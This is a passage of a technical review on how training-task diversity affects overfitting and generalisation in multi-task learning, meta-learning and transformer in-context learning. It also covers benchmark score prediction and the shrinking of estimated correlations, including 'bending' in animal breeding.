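Increasing the number of distinct tasks has clearer benefits. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a grid world to find objects and combine them into a goal object. The tasks differed in map layout, the objects involved, and recipe structure. After training on one set of tasks, the agents continued on a new set with 10,000 unseen layouts or object assignments, or 256 unseen recipe structures.

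When the agents switched to the new set of tasks, their success dropped less if the first set had contained a larger number of distinct tasks. With enough tasks, the drop was close to zero. Seth and colleagues also report better initial performance on the new tasks, so the drop was not smaller just because the agents had done worse on the first set. In a second environment, where agents move objects by bumping into them, increasing the number of object assignments from 1 to 1,000 reduced the drop in the success rate from about 0.95 to about 0.5.

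These results do not contradict those of Myren and colleagues, because the grid-world experiment added tasks, while the earthquake experiment changed only how often each task in a fixed set appeared. In the grid world, the same rules generated the old and new tasks, so each added task showed the agent more of what it would face later. Baxter's theory describes this situation. In the earthquake experiment, giving more weight to one kind of task meant giving less to another.

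Even in the grid world, training on more tasks did not always help. When Seth and colleagues trained agents on a sequence of ten sets of tasks, a little diversity improved learning on later sets, but a lot held it back. The agents' success on new tasks levelled off, although they kept improving on old tasks they no longer practised. An agent can therefore start well on new tasks but still be slow to improve on them. The same pattern appeared in larger networks and with several learning algorithms.

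Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Meta-Learning Out?* that training on tasks with different numbers of classes reduces overfitting to the training tasks. They tested this on images of handwritten characters, with 5 to 20 classes per task. A meta-learning method designed for varying numbers of classes classified 93.27% of the images correctly, compared with 92.86% for a standard one. On a set of photographs, the accuracies were 44.09% and 41.63%. But both methods trained on the same mixed tasks, so the results show which method handles mixed tasks better, not whether mixing them reduces overfitting. Testing that would have required also training the same method on tasks that all have the same number of classes.

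### Memorising the training tasks

A meta-learning model can also fail by learning to ignore a task's examples, which Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call memorisation in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. This can happen when the input alone is enough to identify the training task. The model can then store a solution to every training task and use the input to pick the right one, so it never has to learn how to use a new task's examples.

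The main example is predicting how far an object has turned from its standard position. Each object is a task, and each example is an image of the object together with its angle. An image of an unfamiliar object doesn't show which position is standard, so the model needs the examples to work it out. But with only 50 training objects, the model can memorise their standard positions and recognise the object in each image. It will then predict well on new images of those 50 objects and badly on any other object.

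Formally, memorisation is complete when the prediction carries no information about the task's examples beyond what the input and the model's learned parameters provide. Unlike overfitting within a task, memorisation would not show up in a test on new images of the training objects, and more images of those objects would not fix it.

Yin and colleagues tested two kinds of meta-learning. MAML adapts the network's weights to a task's examples by gradient descent. A conditional neural process (CNP) leaves the weights unchanged and feeds the network a summary of the examples, so it resembles the transformers trained on regression tasks in the next section. On the object problem, training sometimes produced a model that memorised and sometimes one that adapted, depending on the random starting point and the learning rate. The models that memorised had lower training error, so selecting models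 by training error would favour them.

Their remedy limits how much information the model can store about the training tasks. It adds random noise to the weights that do not take part in adaptation, and a penalty keeps the distribution of those weights close to a standard Gaussian. Storing the solutions to many tasks takes precise weights, which increase the penalty, so the model can reach a lower total loss by getting the information from the examples. The model still memorises if the penalty is too weak, and it cannot store even what it needs to do the task if the penalty is too strong.

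The table shows results on new tasks. The object problem is scored by mean squared error over 15 new objects. The other tests use handwritten characters (Omniglot) and photographs (MiniImagenet).

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, MAML, error | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Objects, CNP, error | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Characters, 20 classes, 1 example each, accuracy | 7.8% | 83.3% |
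| Characters, 20 classes, 5 examples each, accuracy | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| Photographs, 5 classes, 1 example each, accuracy | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| Photographs, 5 classes, 5 examples each, accuracy | 41.6% | 53.8% |

With one example per class, MAML without the penalty was barely better than guessing, which would give 5% for the characters and 20% for the photographs. Ordinary regularisation of all the weights helped much less than the penalty. On the object problem, weight decay reduced the CNP's error only from 8.48 to 6.86. The gains on photographs seem less impressive when compared with the 41.1% and 51.0% scored by a method that gives each image the label of the most similar example.

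Yin and colleagues deliberately made the image tests vulnerable to memorisation by giving each class the same label in every task. The usual design shuffles the labels, so a character might be class 3 in one task and class 11 in another, and a model cannot predict the label without using the examples. With shuffled labels, a small penalty slightly improved MAML's results on the characters. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) proposes another penalty for problems with fixed labels. It reports an accuracy gain of about 36% on the characters, both for a method that adapts by gradient descent and for one that does not.

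Shuffling is not possible when the outputs have a fixed meaning. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medication, where each patient is a task and the patient's earlier responses to drugs are the examples. Nobody can randomly reassign drugs to symptoms. If the system can identify its training patients from their symptoms, it may learn to ignore their medical histories, and it will then ignore a new patient's history too. The London schools data allow a similar shortcut. A flexible enough model could use the eight school columns to identify each of the 139 schools and store a separate solution for each, which would not help at a school with a new combination of values.

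## Do models that learn from examples in their input overfit the training tasks too?

A transformer can learn what tasks usually look like, even though it contains no Omega or C. Its weights stay fixed during in-context learning, so any assumptions it has about a new task before reading the examples must come from training. If the training tasks were few or narrow, those assumptions can be wrong in the same way as a badly estimated C.

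Researchers often study this with linear regression, because they can calculate the best possible predictions and compare the model's predictions with them. Each training sequence has a hidden weight vector w, which defines the task. The model reads pairs of inputs x and outputs y, where y = wᵀx + noise, then predicts the output for one more input.

The best predictor for the training data depends on where the weight vectors come from. If every sequence has a new w from a Gaussian distribution, the best predictor is Konobeev and colleagues' formula for a new task. This is ordinary ridge regression when the weights have mean zero, are independent and have equal variance. If the sequences reuse a fixed list of T tasks, the best predictor is a weighted average of the T vectors on the list. Each vector's share is proportional to

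exp(−S/(2σ²)),

where S is that vector's sum of squared errors on the examples and σ² is the noise variance.

Suppose the list contains only two lines through the origin, with slopes 1 and −1, and a new task has a slope of 0.2. Let the noise variance be 0.25 and the average squared input 1, and suppose the noise cancels. Before any examples, the list-based predictor uses a slope of 0, which is nearly right. After one example it uses 0.66, and after five it uses 0.999. Each example shifts more weight to the wrong slope of 1, because that slope fits the examples better than −1 does. Ridge regression would estimate 0.19 from the same five examples.

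This failure differs from the memorisation that Yin and colleagues studied, where the model ignores the examples. Here the inputs look the same in every task, so the model has to use the examples, but it uses them only to choose among the tasks it was trained on.

### How many training tasks are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which predictor a transformer learns. Their network had 8 layers and the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. They drew T tasks, each a vector of 8 weights, from a standard Gaussian and trained the network on 128 million sequences that reused those tasks with new inputs and noise. Each sequence had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25.

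With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the list-based predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it became more like ridge regression. At 1,024, it was better than the list-based predictor on new tasks but worse than ridge regression, and at 32,768 it was about as good as ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on two and four times as many sequences without adding tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the transformer less like ridge regression, so the overfitting got worse. With 32,768 or more, the extra data made it more like ridge regression, so generalisation improved. They place the threshold for learning new tasks between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks.

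A shortage of data per task can't explain the good results above the threshold. With 32,768 tasks, even the shortest training run had about 3,900 sequences for each task, or some 62,000 examples of a problem with eight weights. The list-based predictor would have had a lower training loss, so the transformer handled new tasks well only because it did not fully minimise its training loss. Imprecise memory of the list doesn't explain the results either. Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector on the list with a Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better than this predictor.

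The threshold depends on the model and the problem. For a smaller transformer with 4 layers, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because a smaller network can store fewer solutions. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, also lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. The threshold rose with the number of weights in the problem, from roughly 16,000 tasks for 8 weights to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, or about 2,000 tasks per weight. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space densely, which is exponential in the number of weights.

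It is less clear whether a model above the threshold would stay close to ridge regression with unlimited training. Below the threshold, the small transformer first approached ridge regression and then turned towards the list-based predictor. The turn came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. Above about 1,024 tasks there was no turn, even in runs four times as long, although the trend predicted one. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a simpler model with 10-dimensional tasks, where the test loss rises during training on 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

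*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) is less reassuring. It finds that variety only delays overfitting in a simplified model of text, where the tasks are topics. With enough topics, the general solution appears first and lasts longer the more topics there are, but a solution specialised to the training topics eventually replaces it. Raventós and colleagues saw no such change in their linear regression experiment. This is evidence that variety does more than delay overfitting there, but a finite run can't rule out a later change.

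### Tasks from part of a sphere

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same Gaussian, so adding training tasks also covered the space of tasks better. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of training tasks from how much of the space they cover. They gave every weight vector length 1, so that each task is a point on a sphere, and drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it. They tested the model on tasks from narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

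In most of their experiments, each task had 10 weights and each sequence had 50 examples without noise. For caps below about 120°, the transformer did well inside the cap and got worse outside it. For caps above about 120°, it did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. The critical angle depended on the kind of problem:

| Problem | Cap angle needed |
|---|---|
| Linear regression without noise | about 120° |
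| Linear regression with a noise variance of 0.25 | about 135° |
| Classification into two classes | about 135° |
| Small neural network, all its weights on one sphere | about 60° |
| Small neural network, a separate sphere for each layer | about 135° |

For noise-free linear regression, the angle stayed near 120° in every dimension that Goddard and colleagues tested, and for networks with 2, 3 or 10 layers. They have no theory that explains this. The share of the sphere inside the cap can't explain it, because a 120° cap covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten. The ten-dimensional result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the model had to extend what it had learned to only 6% of the sphere, compared with 25% in three dimensions.

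Training on too few tasks and training on too narrow a range of tasks cause different failures. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks from spherical caps of 15° to 180°. Models trained on few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap did well on new tasks inside it but badly outside. Models did well everywhere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap. Adding tasks fills in the gaps within a cap, but no number of tasks from a 15° cap would include any from the other side of the sphere.

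In these experiments, 2,048 tasks were enough for good results on the whole sphere, far fewer than the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. But the two studies define success differently. Goddard and colleagues required the loss to be below a fixed level, while Raventós and colleagues asked whether more training would improve or worsen the match with ridge regression. Goddard and colleagues also trained on only about 7.4 million sequences, so some of their models might have begun to memorise the list of tasks with more training.

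Specialising in a narrow cap can reduce error on tasks inside it. With a 15° cap in ten dimensions, a model that ignored the examples and always used the pole as its weight vector would have an average squared error of about 0.06. Ordinary least squares would have an error of about 0.5 after five noise-free examples, because five examples leave half of the directions undetermined. Goddard and colleagues found that their specialised transformers beat least squares inside the cap when there were few examples. But if the true weight vector were at the opposite pole, the model that always used the original pole would have an error of 4, four times the error from always predicting zero.

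The best predictor for the training distribution assigns zero probability to tasks outside the cap, so it can't learn a task on the far side however many examples it sees. The transformers did better than this predictor on far-away tasks even when trained on caps of 45°, well below the critical angle. As in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, they generalised because they had not fitted the training distribution exactly.

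### How linear attention learns a covariance

A cap is only one way training tasks can differ from new ones. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) draw T weight vectors as training tasks from a Gaussian with covariance C_train, and draw test tasks from a Gaussian with covariance C_test. They derive the error for any pair of covariances. Their model is linear attention, a simplified transformer layer without the usual nonlinear weighting of examples.

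After some simplification, the model makes a prediction in two steps:

1. It multiplies each example's input by its output and averages the results. After rescaling, this gives a rough estimate of the task's weights, which is right on average but noisy.
2. It multiplies the rough estimate by a matrix Γ, which it learned in training, and uses the result to predict the new output.

With p features and more than about p² training sequences, their analysis gives

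Γ ≈ R(R + sI)⁻¹,

where R is the average of wwᵀ over the T training tasks and s is the variance of the noise in the rough estimate. R is an estimate of C_train from T observations. In a direction where the training tasks have variance λ, the model keeps a share λ/(λ + s) of the rough estimate and discards the rest. This is the same kind of shrinkage as in the formula for a new school, so the model has learned a weight covariance even though nobody gave it one.

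Letey and colleagues show that the test error is approximately

e + tr(C_test K)/p.

The general term e depends on the noise, the training setup and the total variance of the test tasks, but not on the directions in which those tasks vary. The second term measures misalignment through the matrix K, which depends on the training setup. K has the same principal directions as C_train but in reverse order, so it is largest where the training tasks vary least. The misalignment term is therefore large when the new tasks vary mostly in directions where the training tasks vary little. Letey and colleagues prove the reversed order for more than p² training sequences and support it with numerical checks for fewer.

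### When more training tasks raise the error

In one of their simulations, Letey and colleagues used 120 features, 240 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.01. The variance of the training tasks fell evenly from about 2 in the strongest direction to almost 0 in the weakest. The table shows the results of their formula for this case with unlimited training tasks and sequences. The test tasks always have the same total variance.

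| Case | General term | Misalignment term | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, always predicting zero | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Test tasks only in the strongest direction | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Test tasks like the training tasks | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Test tasks only in the weakest direction | 0.21 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

Training raises the general term by 0.20, because the rough estimate is noisy in every direction and the model keeps some of this noise in directions where the training tasks had signal. For test tasks like the training tasks, the misalignment term falls by 0.90, so the total error falls substantially. For test tasks in the weakest direction, it falls by only 0.06, because the model discards 97% of the evidence in that direction. On these tasks, the trained model does worse than one that always predicts zero.

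Their simulations, which used a limited number of sequences, show the same effect as tasks are added. When the training and test tasks were well aligned, adding tasks steadily reduced the error. When they were poorly aligned, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. As in the two-direction example of the previous section, the additional tasks helped the model learn C_train more accurately, which could increase the error on poorly aligned test tasks. This problem disappears if the training tasks vary equally in every direction, because K then treats all directions alike.

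More examples in the input reduce the harm. If every sequence had 100 times as many examples, in both training and testing, s would be 100 times smaller, and the misalignment term for the weakest direction would fall from 0.94 to about 0.05. But if the training tasks never use a direction, λ is zero and the model discards all information about that direction, however many examples the input contains.

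Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, study this extreme case. They train on tasks from several separate subspaces and let the number of examples grow. The model then also learns tasks that combine directions from different subspaces, even though no training task did so. For a test subspace tilted by an angle θ away from all the training directions, the error does not fall below

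q sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of dimensions that the training tasks cover together. With a tilt of 30°, a quarter of the variance that the weights produce in the outputs remains unexplained. Experiments with GPT-2 followed the same pattern.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that models succeed on new tasks that lie in the span of the training tasks, meaning that they combine directions the training tasks used. This can't fully explain Goddard and colleagues' results. Training tasks drawn from even a 15° cap span every direction, yet their transformers failed outside the cap when given five times as many noise-free examples as there were weights to learn. In ten dimensions, tasks from such a cap have on average about 0.6% of their squared weight in each direction perpendicular to the cap's center. Linear attention would heavily shrink its estimates in those directions but would recover with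 enough examples. A full transformer can fit the training distribution more closely, including its average and its edges, and may therefore overfit it in ways that a covariance doesn't capture.

The threshold for the number of tasks is also much lower in linear attention. With long inputs and many sequences, Letey and colleagues find a transition when T equals the rank of C_train, the number of directions the training tasks use. That would be 8 tasks for a problem with 8 weights, compared with more than 16,000 for Raventós and colleagues' transformer. This is probably because linear attention stores only one matrix, which can't serve as a list of separate tasks, while the larger transformer can memorise thousands of them.

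Still, the misalignment term predicted errors well in a less simplified network. Letey and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and the usual nonlinear attention on tasks with 20 weights, and varied C_test. The rank correlation between the misalignment term and the actual error was 0.99. Two simpler measures that also compare variances direction by direction scored 0.98 and 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from that comparison rather than the details of K. A common measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment, scored only 0.39. The test covariances all shared C_train's principal directions, which makes this an easier test than arbitrary tasks would be. A high rank correlation also shows only that the measure orders the errors correctly.

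### When a narrower training set helps

Training on tasks exactly like the test tasks isn't always best. Letey and colleagues used tasks whose weights varied in 100 directions, with the variance in the i-th direction proportional to i⁻ᵃ. For the test tasks, a was 0.9, which puts half of the total variance in the ten strongest directions. When there were few training tasks, training with a larger exponent, which concentrates the tasks in fewer directions, reduced the test error. An exponent of 1.4, for example, would put 79% of the variance in the same ten directions.

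This works because T tasks give only T observations of the covariance, too few to learn 100 directions well. If the model uses them to learn only the ten directions that matter most, it can learn those well, and the directions it leaves out contribute less to the test error. The low-rank versions of Omega that Bonilla and colleagues used for the London schools make a similar trade-off.

The result is consistent with the danger of overfitting, because Letey and colleagues knew C_test and concentrated the training tasks along its strongest directions. Twenty tasks that share a direction by chance, or twenty schools from one city, also form a concentrated training set, but their strongest directions may be ones that new tasks seldom use. Even with the right directions, concentrating the tasks too much made the error rise again. The advantage also shrank as the number of training tasks grew,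 since the model could then learn the weaker directions as well.

### Nonlinear tasks and language models

Some of these findings extend to nonlinear tasks. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on multiples of three cosine curves, one curve at a time, and it learned mixtures of the three from examples. When trained on multiples of only one curve, it got worse as the test function moved away from that curve. The same happened with polynomials. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, also tested GPT-2 on kinds of function absent from training. It behaved as if it were fitting the examples with functions from its training set, and tended to use one with a low error on the new task.

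Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, provide theory for tasks that apply a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. As in Raventós and colleagues' design, the weights come from a finite list, and the theory gives separate errors for listed and new tasks. The outcome depends on where the network applies its nonlinearity. A model that applies a fixed transformation to the inputs before the attention layer can do better on the training tasks when the list is short and training data are plentiful. A model that learns a transformation after the attention layer usually needs fewer training sequences. It also needs far fewer examples in the input, on the order of p rather than the p³ that the fixed transformation needs to capture a cubic pattern. The test tasks in this theory come from the same distribution as the list, so it does not cover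 the kind of mismatch that Letey and colleagues study.

These numbers cannot be applied to language models. Nobody has a list of the tasks in a large collection of text, so we cannot compare T with a threshold or C_train with C_test. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide text into tasks or measure its diversity. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites their work and Goddard and colleagues' as evidence that training data limit what in-context learning can do, but notes that the settings are narrow.

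Direct tests on language models also show a less orderly pattern than a single threshold. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of two openly documented models, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at many points during training. One test swapped the labels on the examples in the input, so that a positive film review counted as negative. A model that follows its training would keep the usual labels, while one that learns from the examples would swap them. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently kept the usual labels and large ones often swapped them.

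However, the same model could switch back and forth between the two behaviours during training. The swings were just as large in another test, where the answers to the example sums happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. The largest OLMo3 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion words and word fragments of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary tests stayed stable throughout. Wen and colleagues also found that how well a model overrode a pattern in one dataset usually did not reliably predict how well it would do so in another, although the link was stronger in larger models.

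These tests measure whether a model follows its examples when a familiar or tempting pattern suggests a different answer, which is only part of what the regression experiments measure. They suggest that there is no single threshold after which a language model generalises reliably to every new task. Wen and colleagues think that general and superficial solutions compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training text determines which kind the model uses. This would fit the finding that larger models generalise more often.

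## How can this overfitting be detected and reduced?

The usual check for overfitting is to measure the error on held-out examples. With several tasks, what this check can detect depends on which tasks the examples come from. Holding out some students at each of the 139 London schools tests predictions for other students at the same schools. This can expose an Omega that shares information between the wrong schools, because such sharing raises the error. But it can't show whether the relations extend to a new school, because any pattern that the training schools happen to share would also hold for their held-out students.

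### Leaving out whole tasks

A test on new tasks has three steps:

1. Set some tasks aside, then estimate Omega or C and choose all the penalty strengths using only the remaining tasks.
2. Give the model a few examples from each held-out task, as many as a real new task would have.
3. Measure the error on the rest of that task's examples, and compare it with the error of a model trained on the few examples alone.

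The number of held-out tasks matters more than the number of examples in each. If sharing hurts performance on 10% of new tasks, a random sample of ten tasks has a 35% chance of including none of the harmed tasks. It takes 29 tasks to bring this chance below 5%.

Zhang, who developed MTRL with Yeung, ran a test of this kind in a PhD thesis. Each task was to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen appliances). Each task in turn served as the new one, with 10% of its reviews used for training. The table gives the percentage of reviews each method misclassified. The cluster method is the Dirichlet process model of Xue and colleagues.

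| New task | Separate model | Clusters | MTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 30.1 | 34.8 | 27.8 |
| DVDs | 30.7 | 33.5 | 28.0 |
| Electronics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 24.5 |
| Kitchen appliances | 23.4 | 25.4 | 21.1 |

Clustering did worse than no sharing on every product, and this was still true with 30% and 50% of the reviews. Zhang attributes this to the tasks having no clear clusters. MTRL learned correlations between 0.49 and 0.73, so merging two tasks into one treats them as more alike than they are. The test covered only four tasks, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of product.

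Testing on randomly held-out tasks can also overestimate how well the model will do on new tasks. If the data contain several schools from each district, a randomly chosen school usually has similar schools from its district in the training set. Holding out a whole district removes them from training. This is the right test if the model will be used in new districts, but it is too pessimistic if the new schools will be in districts already in the data.

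### Where does the gain come from?

A low error on held-out tasks may have causes other than the learned relations, so it helps to compare the model with simpler versions of itself. One version should share nothing between tasks, with every off-diagonal entry of Omega set to zero, and another should pool all the data. Both need the same algorithm and the same amount of tuning as the full model, or the comparison will reflect those differences instead. If pooling does as well as the learned Omega, the tasks may be related, but the differences between the learned correlations are not helping.

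Another useful comparison keeps the learned correlations but assigns them to the wrong tasks. Suppose the model has learned a correlation of 0.8 between schools A and B and another of 0.6 between C and D. Swapping the labels of B and C gives an Omega with the same correlations, but it pairs A with C and B with D. If A and B really have a correlation of 0.8 and A and C are unrelated, predicting A's number from its partner's gives an error of 0.36 with the right pairing and 1.64 with the wrong one. If the shuffled Omega predicts held-out students just as well, the gain did not come from the pairing. This comparison is uninformative when all the correlations are about equal, because shuffling then changes almost nothing.

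Refitting the model to resampled data shows how much Omega varies, but the result depends on what we resample. In the earlier example of ten unrelated tasks with 20 exactly known weights each, the largest chance correlation was typically about 0.5. Resampling the examples would not change the weights, so the correlation would stay the same every time, whereas resampling the 20 features would give it a standard error of about 0.17. To estimate how much C varies, we need to resample whole tasks.

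A relation can appear in nearly every resample and still be meaningless. In the toy problem with three straight lines, the formula gives a correlation of 1 or −1 for any set of slopes, so the steep lines would have a correlation of −1 in almost every resample.

### Predicting a language model's score from earlier models

Relations between tasks can hold among familiar tasks but fail on new ones, as tests of language models show. Running a model on every question in a benchmark is expensive, so benchmark prediction runs it on a few questions and uses the complete results of earlier models to estimate its full score. Here, each language model is a task, and its right and wrong answers are the data.

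Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They split the models into earlier and new ones in two ways. The first split was random, with 75% as earlier models and 25% as new ones. The second used the weakest 50% as earlier models and the strongest 30% as new ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points when each new model answered 50 questions.

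| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression, best of 10,000 random sets of questions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Low-rank completion of the table of results | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Model of question difficulty and ability, with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
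| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression cut the error of the simple average by about 40% on models similar to those it was fitted to, but nearly tripled the error on stronger models. Asking more questions hardly helped. With 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points on the stronger models, compared with 2.0 for the simple average. The regression had learned how answers to particular questions relate to the full score among weaker models, and more answers from the new model did not correct that relation.

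The second split also had fewer earlier models to learn from, but this is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence by measuring how similar each new model was to the earlier ones, based on how often they were right and wrong on the same questions beyond what their scores would produce by chance. Nearly every method except the simple average had larger errors for less similar models.

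Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) does better because it uses the earlier models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. It learns to predict the new model's answer to each question from the earlier models' answers. It then takes the new model's average on the 50 questions, adds the average prediction over the whole benchmark, and subtracts the average prediction over the 50. Suppose the model scores 60% on the sample, and the predictions average 62% there and 58% over the whole benchmark. The sample was apparently 4 points too easy, so the estimate is 56%. If the predictions are useless, the correction is close to zero on average and does little damage. However, AIPW gains less on similar models, and its average advantage on stronger models was only 0.6 points.

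In Zhang and colleagues' results, the best regression had an average error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the simple average had an average error of 3.3 with 100. This contradicts their claim that, even on similar models, the simple average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions.

A newer result is more encouraging. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others, using a rank-2 model of a table of scores covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks. For each of 27 target models, the predictor was trained only on models released earlier. The typical error was 9.20 points with one known score for the target, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

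Some of this improvement comes from how the error is calculated. The reported figure is the median error over all of a model's scores, including the known ones, which count as zero. For a model with 31 scores, the average number in the table, the median with ten known scores is the sixth smallest of the 21 errors on unknown scores. The figure for one known score is a better guide to the error on unknown scores. The test is also easier because a newly released model need not be stronger than all the earlier ones.

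Some recent tests leave out whole clusters. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) holds out an entire family of models at a time, so that a model's close relatives can't help predict its score. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) doesn't require earlier models to have answered the same questions. This makes more old results usable, but they still come from old models.

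### Shrinking the correlations

The simplest remedy is to multiply every estimated correlation by a number between 0 and 1. For the earlier example of two schools with an estimated correlation of 0.9, the table shows the error in predicting the second school's number from the first.

| Correlation the model uses | Error if the truth is 0.2 | Error if the truth is 0.9 | Variance the model calculates |
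|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Halving the estimated correlation from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the error from 1.45 to 1.02 if the true correlation is 0.2, and raises it from 0.19 to 0.39 if the true correlation is 0.9. The reduction is about twice the increase, so halving lowers the error on average if the chance that the true correlation is 0.2 is more than about one in three. The best single value is the average of the plausible correlations, which is 0.55 if 0.2 and 0.9 are equally likely. Halving also makes the model much less overconfident if the true correlation is 0.2, but makes its error bars too wide if the true correlation is 0.9.

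With many pairs of tasks, the best multiplier depends on how large the true correlations are compared with the noise in their estimates. If the true correlations have an average square of r² and the estimates have a standard error of τ, it is

r²/(r² + τ²).

Suppose the true correlations are all 0.2 in size. With 20 independent weights per task, the standard error is about 0.22 and the best multiplier for the estimated correlations is 0.45. With 1,000 weights, the best multiplier is 0.98. In practice we don't know how large the true correlations are, but cross-validation can choose the multiplier, since it is only one number. Noise in the weights already pulls the estimated correlations towards zero, so a multiplier based only on the number of weights would shrink them too far.

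Shrinkage also makes the inverse of Omega less extreme. In the example of ten unrelated tasks and 20 weights, the estimated eigenvalues of Omega lie between roughly 0.09 and 2.9 instead of all being 1. Halving the correlations moves these limits to 0.55 and 1.95. The inverse's largest eigenvalue then falls from more than 11 to less than 2, so a chance result no longer makes a pattern almost impossible under the model.

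When all the tasks resemble one another, as schools in one city might, zero is a poor target for shrinkage, and each estimated correlation can instead be pulled towards the average of them all. For 139 schools, this average uses 9,591 pairs, so it is much less noisy than any single estimate. However, pulling towards it can worsen predictions for unusual tasks. Suppose the average correlation is 0.6, and one school is unrelated to the others but has an estimated correlation of 0.1 with each. Moving this estimate halfway to the average raises it to 0.35. The error in predicting this school from one other would then rise from 1.01 to 1.12, compared with 1.00 if the other school were not used.

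### Bending in animal breeding

Animal breeders met the same problem decades ago. They select animals on several traits at once, such as body weight and wool quality, by giving each animal a weighted score called a selection index. The best weights depend on two covariance matrices. P describes how the traits vary together among animals, and G describes how their inherited parts vary together. P is fairly easy to estimate, but breeders have to estimate G by comparing relatives, and that estimate is much noisier.

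The index uses the matrix P⁻¹G. Each of its eigenvalues is the heritability of some combination of traits, meaning the share of that combination's variation that is genetic. Sampling error spreads the eigenvalues out, as it does for Omega. The index then favours combinations that seem highly heritable by chance, so the breeder expects more progress than the next generation shows.

In 1981, Hayes and Hill proposed "bending", which pulls the eigenvalues towards their average. If the estimated eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, their average is 0.4, and bending them halfway gives 0.65, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15. This removes the impossible negative heritability and lowers the suspiciously high one. Bending halfway replaces G with the average of G and 0.4P, so it pulls the genetic correlations towards the correlations among the observed traits, which the breeder knows more accurately, rather than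 towards zero. This works well if the two kinds of correlation are similar but does harm if they differ.

Gunawan and James (1986), in *The use of 'bending' in multiple trait selection*, checked the eigenvalues of covariance matrices for weight and wool traits in sheep. The phenotypic matrix (P) was generally valid. When a genetic matrix was not, they bent it before calculating the selection index. The breeder still has to decide how far to bend. BOKU's *About the BENDING-Programs* describes software that can choose the amount automatically, given some prior knowledge. The document recommends bending any genetic covariance matrix estimated from a small or poorly structured sample.

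### Estimating fewer numbers

Low-rank versions of Omega reduce overfitting by allowing only a few patterns across the tasks. On the school data, rank 2 performed better than both lower and higher ranks. Low-rank versions assume that a few patterns explain most of the relations between tasks, so they will probably miss a pattern that involves only two of the 139 schools.

*Sparse Bayesian Multi-Task Learning* (Archambeau, Guo and Zoeter) combines a low-rank Omega with an extra variance that is the same for every task and a prior that removes irrelevant features. In an artificial problem with five tasks and 50 features, the true correlations between tasks were all 0.9 or −0.9. The method recovered the correlations and the relevant features, and predicted better than ordinary least squares. However, ordinary least squares is a weak baseline when there are barely more examples than features,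 and strong correlations in two opposite groups suit a low-rank model.

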